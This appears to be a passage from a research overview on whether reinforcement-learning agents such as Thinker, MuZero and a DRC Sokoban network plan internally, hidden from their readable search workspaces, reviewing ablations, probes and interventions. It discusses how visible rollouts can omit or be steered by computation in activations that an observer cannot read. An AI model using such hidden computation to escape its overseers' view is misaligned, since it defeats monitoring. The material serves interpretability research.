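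The heuristic fails on boards where the left box can move out of the way in time. If training contains many pairs of nearly identical boards with different search results, a network that computes routes will have a lower loss than one that relies on the heuristic. Search targets probably encourage look-ahead most in such positions. But the network could instead learn a more detailed heuristic, or use look-ahead for a few forcing sequences and heuristics for everything else.

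The network's depth also limits planning, because a plan in which each step depends on the one before needs enough successive layers to compute it. The part of MuZero that processes observations has 16 residual blocks, which is enough for some step-by-step computation but not for following a line of play indefinitely.

Distillation is therefore a reason to think a network might plan, but it doesn't show that a particular network does. Researchers have found look-ahead in at least one chess network trained this way, and a later section examines that evidence.

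### How the network decides what the search tries

Influence also runs from the network to the search, through the prior. A small worked example shows how strong this influence can be.

Suppose there are two moves, A and B, and c is 1.25. The search has found a value of 0.5 for A. B's true value is 0.8, but the search hasn't tried it yet, so it counts B's value as 0, following MuZero's rule for unvisited moves.

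First, let the network's prior be 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. After n visits to A and none to B, the scores are

A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.95 × √n / (1 + n)

B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × √n / (1 + 0) = 0.0625√n

As the search keeps visiting A, A's score falls towards 0.5 and B's score slowly rises. The search tries B when B's score overtakes A's. With a prior of 0.30 for B, the factor in A's score becomes 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875, and B's score becomes 0.375√n.

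| Prior for B | Visits to A so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 0.666 | 0.438 | A |
| 0.05 | 98 | 0.61874 | 0.61872 | A |
| 0.05 | 99 | 0.618 | 0.622 | B |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.850 | 0.750 | A |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0.826 | 0.839 | B |

The search first tries B after 99 visits to A with the low prior, but after only 5 with the higher one. With the low prior, a search of 50 simulations would therefore visit only A, and someone reading the workspace would see no sign that B was the better move. B appears within 50 simulations only if its prior is above about 0.076.

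Training the network on these searches widens the difference, because it reinforces the low prior for B but corrects the higher one. With the low prior, the visit shares are 100% for A and 0% for B, so training pushes the network's probability for B below 5%. With the higher prior, suppose the search correctly estimates B at 0.8 on the first visit and neither value changes afterwards. After 50 simulations, it has visited B 34 times and A 16 times, so training pushes the probability for B from 30% towards 68%.

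These visit shares also match the theory closely. For the higher prior, the exact solution to Grill and colleagues' optimization problem is about 0.68 for B and 0.32 for A. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as the policy that makes the selection scores of all moves equal, and after 50 simulations the two scores here are close, at 0.864 for A and 0.876 for B. But with the low prior, the search has no real information about B. Grill and colleagues identify this as a weakness of using visit counts as targets, because the target improves only for moves that the search has tried at least once.

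Several features of the real programs weaken the effect. AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior during training to encourage exploration, which could lift B above the threshold. Longer searches lower the threshold for B, to about 0.015 with 800 simulations. MuZero also increases c very slightly as the search goes on, so it first visits B after 98 visits instead of 99. But real games often have dozens of legal moves, so many moves must have low priors.

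The prior's influence can also be useful. He et al. trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The learned model predicted returns less accurately as the policy moved further from the one that had collected the training data. The prior keeps the search closer to moves for which the model is more accurate, so removing its influence could make the rollouts less reliable. The drawback is that a move to which the network has consistently given low probability may be missing from the rollouts, and the model may also have had too little training data on that move to evaluate it accurately.

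The network can filter the workspace in this way without any hidden planning, because its prior for B could come from a crude heuristic. If the prior instead comes from planning in the activations, the example is a case of the steering relation, because a hidden process selects the possibilities that the visible search examines.

He et al. found that MuZero's model supports only limited policy improvement. They speculate that the model may work less like a simulator for finding better plans and more like extra internal computation that gives the agent better value and policy estimates. If so, even the steps inside the search might resemble the hidden computation of a network without a workspace.

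### Reward, limits and the cost of imagining

Agents that learn only from reward have another reason to plan internally. Their reward depends on what they do in the game, regardless of where they compute it. Unless the designers add a separate objective, training does not favour computation that an observer can read.

Limits on the workspace make computation inside the network more valuable. Thinker's rollouts stop after five moves, so the network has to estimate whatever happens later. *Thinker* notes that in the Atari game Qbert, the player decides to move to a different box only once every five or more actions, so a five-step rollout covers roughly one real decision. Chung and colleagues found no apparent advantage from imagination in that game. To anticipate a longer sequence of decisions, the network would have to do some of the computation itself, beyond what the rollouts contain.

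Imagining also takes computing time. On the same hardware, Chung and colleagues needed about one day to train an ordinary agent on Sokoban, two days for DRC and seven for Thinker. This gives Thinker's designers a reason to want a faster network, but training gives the agent no incentive to save imaginary steps, because their number is fixed and using them doesn't reduce its reward.

The incentive is different for an agent that can decide when to imagine, such as the maze network of Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar. To learn when to run a rollout, a network needs some indication beforehand of whether the rollout is likely to help. In a familiar corridor with one exit, another rollout would probably return the action the network would take anyway. At a junction where two routes seem equally good, a rollout is more likely to change the choice.

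The decision whether to run a rollout is itself a hidden computation, since the network makes it before anything new appears in the workspace. It needn't involve planning, because a network could learn from experience that junctions are difficult. But if training discourages unnecessary rollouts, the network benefits from handling more situations internally, and the workspace will be empty more often. An observer who sees no rollout cannot tell whether the move was easy or the network worked it out in its activations.

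An agent could also learn to ignore its world model. This is most likely when the model's predictions are poor, or when the agent learns to choose good actions directly before it learns to interpret the rollouts. By the time the model becomes accurate, the agent may have little to gain from using it. Chung and colleagues' Thinker design allows this, but their trained agents do use the model.

### How a workspace can hold the network back

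The pressures described so far favour computation inside the network, but a workspace can also reduce what the network learns. An unexpected result from Thinker suggests how.

Chung and colleagues trained a version of Thinker with K = 1, which has no imaginary steps. They compared it with an ordinary agent that used the same learning algorithm and a similar network on the ordinary game. The K = 1 version still receives the tree representation, but without rollouts this mainly gives it the value and base policy for the real board. Despite this extra information, it performed worse than the ordinary agent. With K = 2, which allows one imaginary step per move, Thinker performed better than the ordinary agent.

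Chung and colleagues first suspected the input format, since Thinker's actor receives the world model's hidden state instead of the real board. When they gave it the real board instead, performance stayed the same.

Chung and colleagues' next explanation concerns the critic, which estimates the value of each situation and is trained together with the actor. In Thinker, the two share most of their layers. In an ordinary agent, learning to estimate values helps the shared layers develop a useful representation of the board. But Thinker's tree representation already contains a good value estimate. Chung and colleagues speculate that the critic relies on this estimate and makes little use of the board, which leaves the actor with a worse representation.

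Chung and colleagues then masked the tree representation at random with a probability of 0.20, and performance returned to the level of the ordinary agent. This fits their explanation, because a critic that sometimes loses the supplied value has to learn to estimate it from the board. The result is not conclusive, because random masking might also help training in other ways, and they do not report examining what the actor's layers had learned.

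K = 1 produces no rollouts, so the supplied value in this experiment comes from the value-policy network. The same problem could still arise with a full workspace. When the actor receives returns that already reflect a comparison of several routes, it gains less from learning to compare routes itself. Any planning it might have developed on the ordinary game could then remain weak or never appear, which would be a form of replacement.

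But in Thinker, the value-policy network still has to produce those values. The workspace may therefore discourage planning in the actor but encourage it in the value-policy network, where it would be just as hard to observe.

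## How well do these agents perform when the workspace is removed or spoiled?

Most of these agents score lower without their rollouts, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to most of the score, depending on the agent and the game. The size of the drop indicates how much an agent relies on its workspace when it acts. It is weaker evidence about hidden planning, because a score does not show how the policy network produced it.

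### Direct and mediated effects

A workspace can improve an agent's play in two ways. The current rollouts can help the agent choose its action, which is a *mediated effect* because it passes through the rollouts. The workspace may also have improved the agent's networks during training, mainly by distillation. This is a *direct effect* because the improvements reach the action along direct paths and remain when the rollouts are removed.

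Separating the two takes three scores. Y(full) is the score of the complete agent. Y(removed) is the score of an agent that trained with a workspace but acts without rollouts. Y(never) is the score of an agent that never had a workspace. Then

Y(full) − Y(never) = [Y(full) − Y(removed)] + [Y(removed) − Y(never)]

The left side is the total effect of the workspace, the first bracket is the mediated effect, and the second is the direct effect.

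Hidden planning can contribute to all three scores. If distillation has taught the network to plan, that planning raises Y(removed) and appears in the direct effect. If a hidden plan only steers the rollouts, it has no effect once the rollouts are removed, so the subtraction puts its contribution in the mediated effect. If an agent without a workspace also learns to plan, as DRC seems to, its planning raises Y(never) and is not counted in the total effect.

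Good play without rollouts is compatible with hidden planning but does not prove it, because heuristics can also raise scores. Poor play doesn't disprove hidden planning either, because input without rollouts may differ from the input the network was trained on.

Retraining the agent without rollouts avoids the unfamiliar input, but the retrained network may develop planning that the original network never needed. Its score therefore measures how well an agent can perform without rollouts, but doesn't show how the original agent chose its actions.

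### Thinker on Atari

Thinker's base policy imitates the full agent without rollouts, so its score already gives Y(removed), the performance without the workspace. Chung and colleagues trained Thinker on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, and trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the ordinary games for comparison. Their scores are human-normalized, so 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester.

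| Agent | Median over 57 games | Mean over 57 games |
|---|---|---|
| Full Thinker agent | 261% | 1372% |
| Thinker's base policy | 160% | 807% |
| Same algorithm without a workspace | 102% | 514% |

The total effect is 159 points when calculated from medians, of which 101 (64%) are mediated and 58 (36%) are direct. The means give nearly the same split, 66% to 34%. Both splits are rough, because a difference between two medians is not the same as a typical difference within a game, and a few games with very high scores dominate the means.

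The direct effect of 58 points also has more than one possible explanation. The base policy learns by imitation and reuses each stored move about six times, whereas the comparison agent learns from reward. Imitating a strong player may be an easier way to learn good heuristics. The comparison also doesn't test what Thinker's actor could do without rollouts, because the base policy belongs to the value-policy network, not the actor.

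The individual games vary much more than the medians suggest:

| Game | Full agent | Base policy | No workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper Command | 843,973 | 43,691 | 1,046 |
| Seaquest | 432,855 | 32,993 | 1,501 |
| Breakout | 840 | 661 | 594 |
| Qbert | 34,849 | 20,185 | 18,492 |
| Hero | 2,988 | 2,984 | 13,117 |
| Asterix | 85,254 | 238,993 | 279,440 |

In Chopper Command, about 95% of the total effect is mediated, but the rest is still a large improvement, since the base policy scores about 40 times as much as the agent that never had a workspace. The full agent more than triples its base policy's score in seven games, six of them shooting games. Chung and colleagues think the agent benefits in shooting games from predicting the paths of fast-moving objects, which may be hard to learn without a workspace.

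A small gap between the full agent and the base policy can mean that the agent learned little, rather than that the network absorbed everything the rollouts had to offer. In Hero, the two scores are almost equal, but both are less than a quarter of the score without a workspace. The agent never learned to play the game well, so the base policy had little skill to absorb. The pattern is the same in Alien, where the full agent scores 230 and the base policy 229, compared with 13,869 without a workspace.

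The full agent outscores its base policy in 46 games, ties in two and loses in nine, mostly by small margins. In Asterix, however, the base policy scores nearly three times as much as the full agent it imitates. The rollouts may mislead the actor in that game, but the scores come from a single training run. Chung and colleagues repeated only five games with different random seeds, and the full agent's score in one of them, Battle Zone, ranged from 31,110 to 78,740. The base policy and the full agent do come from the same run, so comparing them is less noisy than the comparison with the separately trained agent.

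In Chung and colleagues' Qbert experiments, the full agent's final score, averaged over three seeds, was 73% higher than its base policy's and well above that of the agent without a workspace. These scores fit poorly with their observation that imagination gave no apparent advantage in the game.

### Spoiled rollouts in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues ran most of their ablations on Sokoban, which is a better test of planning than most Atari games. After 50 million frames, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same algorithm without a workspace. They also tested an agent trained with stages of K = 20 steps at other values of K. They report that planning still improved significantly on the base policy at the end of training, so distillation had not made the rollouts redundant, at least in this game.

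They also trained separate agents with K set to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. An agent with K = 10 did as well as one with K = 20. Raising the maximum rollout length from 5 to 10 moves slowed learning at first but made little difference to the final result. So the agent needs some rollouts, but adding more or making them longer soon stops helping.

The content of the rollouts matters too. In another version, random moves replaced all the imaginary actions, and the agent trained only its real ones. Performance fell significantly, although the actor still had all its direct paths. The actor therefore wasn't ignoring its workspace, and it didn't learn to make up for bad rollouts within the same amount of training. Some of the loss could also come from worse training, since the base policy imitates the full agent and may have been weaker in this version.

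Chung and colleagues next removed the hints (the summaries of earlier rollouts), the actor's memory, or both.

| Hints | Memory | Result in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Normal performance |
| No | Yes | Slower learning and slightly lower final performance |
| Yes | No | About the same as normal |
| No | No | The agent fails to learn to plan |

The versions without memory use an ordinary three-layer network, with 200 units per layer, in place of the recurrent network. With hints, this actor did about as well as the original. Thinker's results therefore don't depend on anything the recurrent network computes from one step to the next, including any hidden planning. The original actor might still plan there, even though strong play doesn't require it. The versions without memory also kept the recurrent value-policy network and the convolutional network that processes the hidden state.

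Without hints or memory, the actor could see only the current node and a few facts about the real board, so it couldn't compare the rollout it was running with earlier ones. Its failure suggests that its convolutional network couldn't plan well enough from the hidden state to largely make up for losing track of earlier rollouts.

Changing what a workspace's model learns to predict can also spoil the workspace. Chung and colleagues removed the training objective that makes the model predict future boards, and performance in Sokoban dropped. The actor receives no predicted images in the main experiments, so this objective probably helps by improving the model's activations and values. In Breakout, a model trained to match every pixel equally produced good-looking frames without the ball, which undermined the benefit of planning.

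### How much of the benefit comes from the value estimates

Removing the base policy and its values harmed Thinker more than removing the memory. The agent failed to learn at all, although it still received the model's hidden state. The actor could in principle have worked out values from the hidden state, but Chung and colleagues think this was too hard to learn. They also think that without values the agent had no easy way to judge a rollout that ended before the level did.

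The experiment in which the actor received only the tree representation supports the same conclusion. The agent's fixed base policy was only slightly better than random play, with an average return of 0.12 in Sokoban, where the maximum is about 14. Chung and colleagues compared this agent with exhaustive search, which tries every sequence of moves up to some length.

| Imaginary and real steps per stage | Exhaustive search with similar results | Model simulations that search needs |
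|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | 3 moves deep | 155 |
| K = 20 | Slightly better at 4 moves deep | 780 |
| K = 40 | Slightly worse at 5 moves deep | 3,905 |

Here the agent kept improving up to K = 40, whereas in the main experiments it stopped improving at K = 10. Chung and colleagues suggest that a trained value-policy network predicts values at the end of a rollout accurately enough to make a longer search unnecessary. The agent also solved less than 30% of levels, instead of 95%, because its base policy was weak.

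Removing the rollouts therefore measures only part of the full agent's lookahead. The value estimates could still come from hidden planning or from heuristics, and none of these ablations distinguishes the two.

### Why 20 steps can match 1,280 simulations

Chung and colleagues also ran Monte Carlo tree search on the model that a trained Thinker agent had learned. The search needed 1,280 simulations per move to solve as many Sokoban levels as the agent did with 20 steps. The actual difference is larger, because Thinker's 20 steps include the real move and any imaginary moves to boards it has already visited.

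The actor may plan in its own activations, using the model's hidden state, and need the rollouts only to fill gaps. But at least three other explanations could account for some or all of the difference.

First, Thinker may have learned a better way to search. Its agents tend to follow one line for several moves and reset when it turns out badly, for instance after pushing a box into a position it can't leave. Chung and colleagues measured search quality by how far the best rollout in each stage exceeded the value estimate for the real board. On the same model, the trained agent found very good rollouts only slightly more often than tree search's selection rule or random moves did. These rare cases may still matter a lot, because most of them were levels that the agent solved or nearly solved in imagination and would probably have failed without planning.

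Second, tree search may make poor use of what it finds. It chooses a move mainly by visit count, and visit counts stay close to the policy network's prior when the search is short. Under the formula from the previous section, with five moves and c = 1.25, the weight λ on the prior is about 0.22 after 20 simulations but only 0.03 after 1,280. A short search therefore can't easily move away from the prior, even if it has already found a better move. Thinker's actor relies more on the best rollout return. With a setting that favours the most-visited move, tree search chose that move more than 80% of the time, but only about half of those choices also had the highest rollout return.

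Third, the model may suit Thinker better than it suits tree search. The model learned from games that Thinker played, so its value estimates may be less reliable for the sequences of moves that a different search explores.

The experiment with the weak base policy is a partial check, because the actor there received no hidden state. With K = 10, it did about as well as tree search with 60 simulations, a sixfold difference. In the main experiment, the difference was 64-fold. Learned search can therefore beat tree search without the hidden state, but its advantage was much smaller in that experiment. The hidden state could explain the larger advantage in the main experiment, though the two experiments also differ in their models, base policies and level of play.

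A more direct test would keep the trained agent's rollouts but choose each real move with a simple rule, such as taking the move with the highest rollout return. If the rule solved as many levels as the agent, the actor would need no information beyond the rollouts to choose real moves. If it solved far fewer, the actor would have to be using other information, such as the hidden state. Hidden planning could still steer the rollouts in either case.

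### Similar scores without a workspace

DRC comes close to Thinker in Sokoban without any rollouts. Chung and colleagues compared the percentage of levels that several agents had solved after the same number of real frames:

| Agent | After 20 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, from its original paper | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, as Chung and colleagues reproduced it | 68% | 92% |
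| I2A | 21% | 43% |
| IMPALA with a residual network | 14% | 45% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

An agent evidently does not need a workspace to play Sokoban well, and having one is not enough, since I2A and MuZero did much worse than DRC at this stage of training. The network's design matters at least as much. Chung and colleagues attribute DRC's results to an architecture that suits the game well.

The comparison favors Thinker in one respect, because it counts only real frames, and Thinker takes 19 imaginary steps for each one. It also doesn't show that Thinker and DRC work in similar ways. Thinker might use its rollouts for the planning that DRC does in its activations, or it might plan in both. Total scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because two agents can solve 95% and 93% of levels by different methods.

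### MuZero with and without search

The most systematic ablation of this kind concerns MuZero. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three uses of its search: producing training targets for the network, choosing actions while collecting training data, and choosing actions during the final test. They compared five versions:

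- **One-Step** looks only one move ahead to produce training targets, and acts directly from the policy network.
- **Learn** uses the full search for training targets only.
- **Data** uses the full search only to choose actions during training.
- **Learn+Data** uses it for both, but acts from the policy network alone in the test.
- **Full MuZero** uses the search for all three.

The eight test environments were two Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero), a simplified maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, 9x9 Go, and three simulated control tasks. The control tasks were swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah-like figure run, and making a humanoid stand. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with ten random seeds and scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

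One-Step had a median score of 46.7%, Data 66.7%, Learn 68.5% and Learn+Data 90.3%. Learn+Data, which does not search at test time, therefore retains 43.6 (82%) of the 53.3 points between One-Step and full MuZero. One-Step still looks one move ahead in training, so it only approximates an agent that never had a workspace. With that caveat, most of the total effect is direct in MuZero but mediated in Thinker's Atari results.

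The medians hide large differences between environments:

| Environment | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| 9x9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |

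MuZero can usually do without search at test time, but Acrobot and Go are clear exceptions. Without search, its Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203. In Go, MuZero with search won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but the policy network alone won only 40%.

In Sokoban, full MuZero solved 97% of levels and the policy network alone solved 85%, so the network alone failed five times as often (15% versus 3%). If heuristics are enough for the easier levels and the harder ones need planning, most of the search's contribution may lie in that 12-point difference.

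A policy network that solves 85% of Sokoban levels in a single pass is a good candidate for hidden planning. Search targets were essential to its training, since the Data version solved no levels. But the part of the network that processes the board has only four residual blocks, which leaves little room for a long computation in which each step depends on the last. MuZero's Sokoban model contains a recurrent network of the DRC type, but MuZero uses it only to predict the results of imagined moves, so it isn't running when the policy network acts alone.

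Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the losses may be small because many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, don't demand much sophisticated reasoning. An agent with good heuristics would then lose little without search, and there would be no need to suppose that its network plans.

How far a network can replace search seems to depend heavily on the task, and depth alone doesn't explain the differences. All three control tasks used the same small network, but scores fell by two-thirds on Acrobot and about 5% on Cheetah. The Go network was deeper than the Sokoban network, with six residual blocks, but its performance fell far more.

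### Shallow search and extra search

A policy network can become strong even when it is trained with little search. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of two moves during training, the policy network reached reasonable performance in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two games, but they made little difference in most of the other environments and hurt performance in Minipacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn an effective policy in Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

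The gains from short searches can accumulate over rounds of training, so we can't tell from a network's strength how deep any one search went or whether the network itself looks ahead.

Giving a trained agent more search often helps little. In Atari, MuZero's performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well with just one, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". This claim is about performance, since a network can gain the benefits of search without learning a search procedure. In Go, by contrast, MuZero continued to improve with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training.

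The plateau in Atari may occur because the network already knows most of what the search could find, or because the learned model is too inaccurate for more search to be useful. Schrittwieser and colleagues favour the second explanation for the contrast with Go. Hamrick and colleagues tested it in seven environments, not including Go, by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. Searches of 25 to 625 simulations then improved on the normal agent by a median of only about 2 percentage points. Model errors therefore can't explain most of the plateau in those environments, though errors in the value and policy networks may still limit the search.

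One exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the true simulator. Part of that gain may be unfair, because the simulator contains information the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Unlike Thinker's, MuZero's imagined states are internal activations, not pictures that a person could look at. Hamrick and colleagues therefore trained some versions to reconstruct the observation at each imagined step. This made learning faster in most cases but barely changed how much the search contributed. So MuZero's policy network doesn't seem to need an unreadable model to perform well.

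### Search without the policy network

The opposite experiment keeps the search but removes the policy network's influence on it. If the visible search accounted for most of the agent's performance, it should remain useful without this guidance.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper and doesn't use the policy network. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, an agent that examined all five moves and picked the highest-valued one did substantially worse than the policy network alone. This is probably because the value network had learned from situations the policy tends to reach, so its estimates for unlikely moves could be badly wrong. Someone reading such a search would see correct predictions of the next board alongside misleading values.

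He and colleagues ran a similar test on MuZero agents for two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and for Breakout. They gave every move the same prior and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Search in the learned model then worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in the other two. Even in Cart Pole it did much worse than search with the true rules, so errors in the model were at least part of the cause.

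Restoring the policy prior let the search improve on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout. The prior also keeps the search near moves that the model predicts well, so the policy network contributes to good rollouts as well as to good play without them.

These results differ somewhat from the small losses that Hamrick and colleagues found in most environments. In all three of He and colleagues' environments, MuZero played substantially better throughout training with its normal search, including the value network, than with its policy network alone. The disagreement may be due to differences in the two studies' tasks and training set-ups. He and colleagues also mention that a policy network may gain little from search once it is close to optimal.

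In Breakout, the normal search beat the policy network, but the search without a value network did not, so the value estimates probably account for much of the search's advantage in that game. Similarly, Thinker failed to learn in Sokoban without its values. In both agents, the rollouts seem to help mainly when a network estimates the value of the states they reach.

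## How do we know that a network without a workspace can plan internally?

The clearest evidence comes from the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban without a world model or rollouts. Researchers have read plans from its activations, watched those plans improve before the agent moved, and altered them to change what the agent did. Because the network has no workspace, the plans can't be copies of rollouts.

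### How the DRC works

Guez and colleagues built the DRC from standard components, with nothing resembling a search tree or a simulator. A convolutional encoder turns the board into a grid of numbers, which three ConvLSTM layers process. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory is a grid. In the version that Bush and colleagues studied, each layer's memory has 32 numbers for every square of the 8x8 board. A layer updates each square using the 3x3 patch around it.

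One pass through the three layers is called a tick, and the network runs three ticks before every move. If i(t) is the encoded board at step t and f is one pass through the layers, the internal state s changes as follows:

s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n − 1)) for n = 1, 2, 3, starting from s(t, 0) = s(t − 1, 3)

This makes nine layer updates per move. The network also carries its state over from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation over many moves.

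The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board, which lets distant squares affect each other sooner than the 3x3 patches alone would allow. After the third tick, a few ordinary layers turn the result into action probabilities and a value estimate.

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by reinforcement learning on reward alone. They did not train it to imitate a search algorithm or to predict the next board.

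### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board doesn't change during these *thinking steps*, but the network keeps running. The agents' performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not a grid, did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and found a similar gain, 4.7% with six thinking steps. Levels with long solutions benefited most. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

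The experimenters also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for as long as a circle would have taken, it usually then made the same moves as it had after circling. And when they retrained the network in a version of the game that penalized standing still less than moving, it learned to replace much of its circling with standing still. Training seems to have taught the agent to accept a penalty in exchange for more time to compute.

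These results show that the network uses extra computation, but not what it computes. If the network had learned the heuristic "do not block a corridor that still has a box in it", it would need several ticks to combine information from distant squares, so more time would help even if it never compared possible futures. Strong play also doesn't require extra thinking steps. Guez and colleagues trained a residual network, which has no memory and can't use thinking steps, and it solved 96% of the test levels, compared with 99% for the DRC.

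### A plan in the form of a map

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent until it solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and then probed its memory. For each square, they looked for the direction in which the next box will leave it and the side from which the agent will next step onto it. "Never" was a possible answer for both.

Their main probes take as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. Each probe has five possible outputs, so it has just 160 parameters.

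The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be highly accurate but useless. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is how often the probe is right when it gives that answer, and recall is how many of the true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five answers, so "left" counts as much as "never".

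In all three layers, probes on the network's activations had a macro F1 above 0.8 for the agent's approach and above 0.86 for box pushes. The same kind of probe, trained on the raw board, reached only about 0.2 and 0.25. This baseline is rather easy to beat, because it is hard to predict where a box will go from the contents of one square. A fairer comparison gives both probes a 3x3 patch. If we average the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each answer, the raw-board probe reaches only about 0.46 and 0.52, while the probes on the network's activations reach at least 0.88 and 0.93.

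Together, the answers for all 64 squares form a map of arrows. The arrows usually join into paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow may be missing or wrong.

A plan could also be a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested this with probes that took a layer's entire memory as input and predicted the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters but only slightly beat the raw-board baseline. The network therefore doesn't seem to store its plan as a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

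### How the plans develop

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the map of arrows after each tick. With each tick, the map predicted what the agent would later do steadily better. If the arrows came from a lookup of stored responses, there would be no reason to expect them to improve with extra time.

In many levels, arrows first appeared beside a box and extended towards a target. In others, they started at a target and extended back towards a box. Sometimes a route grew from both ends and met in the middle. Several routes could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel, bidirectional search, whereas standard tree search extends one line at a time and only forwards.

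The network also changed some routes after forming them. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor. A box there would have blocked the agent's way to another box, and over the next few ticks the route changed to a longer one that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the network redirected the other.

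The researchers designed most of these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it. For a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues built 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. Each level had a box and a target at the far end of the corridor, and a second box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the second box straight onto its target earns a quick reward but makes the level unsolvable. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To reach that threshold, it needed two thinking steps for ten squares and three for fourteen.

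During those steps, a path extended backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the network changed its plan and moved the second box out of the way. A heuristic that checked only the squares near the entrance would take the same time for every corridor.

The network also drew routes in levels with no player on the board, and in levels with five or six boxes instead of four. When the researchers added a wall across a route in the middle of an episode, the network found another way round. It was less reliable when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, and sometimes did not use the shortcut.

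*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) looks for the mechanism behind this growth in the network's individual components. The network stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The study describes the plan in terms of these channels, without linear probes. It attributes the extension of plans to the network's convolution kernels, the small filters that combine neighbouring squares. Since these kernels are 3x3, one application can carry an arrow only to an adjacent square, which fits the gradual growth that Bush and colleagues saw.

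### Changing the plans

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the map by writing false plans into it. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or long path, and another 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or long route. Without interference, the agent chose the short option.

At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short option. They also added an arrow at the start of the long option until the agent took it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by taking the long option, so confusing the network would not have been enough. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

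| Layer altered | Agent takes the long path | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Even so, the probe vectors worked better in every layer. The whole map also changed to fit the new plan, including squares the researchers had not touched.

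Another experiment made the agent play better. In a further 200 levels with a corridor, the agent always failed without extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues added an arrow into the corridor, an arrow that moved the nearby box aside, or both. With suitable settings, the agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Damaging a network is unlikely to have this effect. The improvement depended on the layer, and in layer 2 the box arrow alone worked no better than a random vector.

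Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. They looked for the smallest change to the activations h that would raise a probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level α. If p is the probe's vector for that direction, the new activations are

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Changing a box's direction altered the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. The failures often involved pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

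This seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' finding that changing the agent's path succeeded more often than changing box routes. Differences in levels and methods may explain the conflict. Bush and colleagues offered the agent two workable paths and altered several squares at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the current square, so the rest of the map still contained the old plan. In a simple level with two equally good paths, their agent did follow a changed direction. They suggest that the network prioritizes box routes and uses the agent's own path as secondary guidance, which makes sense because the boxes are the hard part of Sokoban.

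### Does this count as planning?

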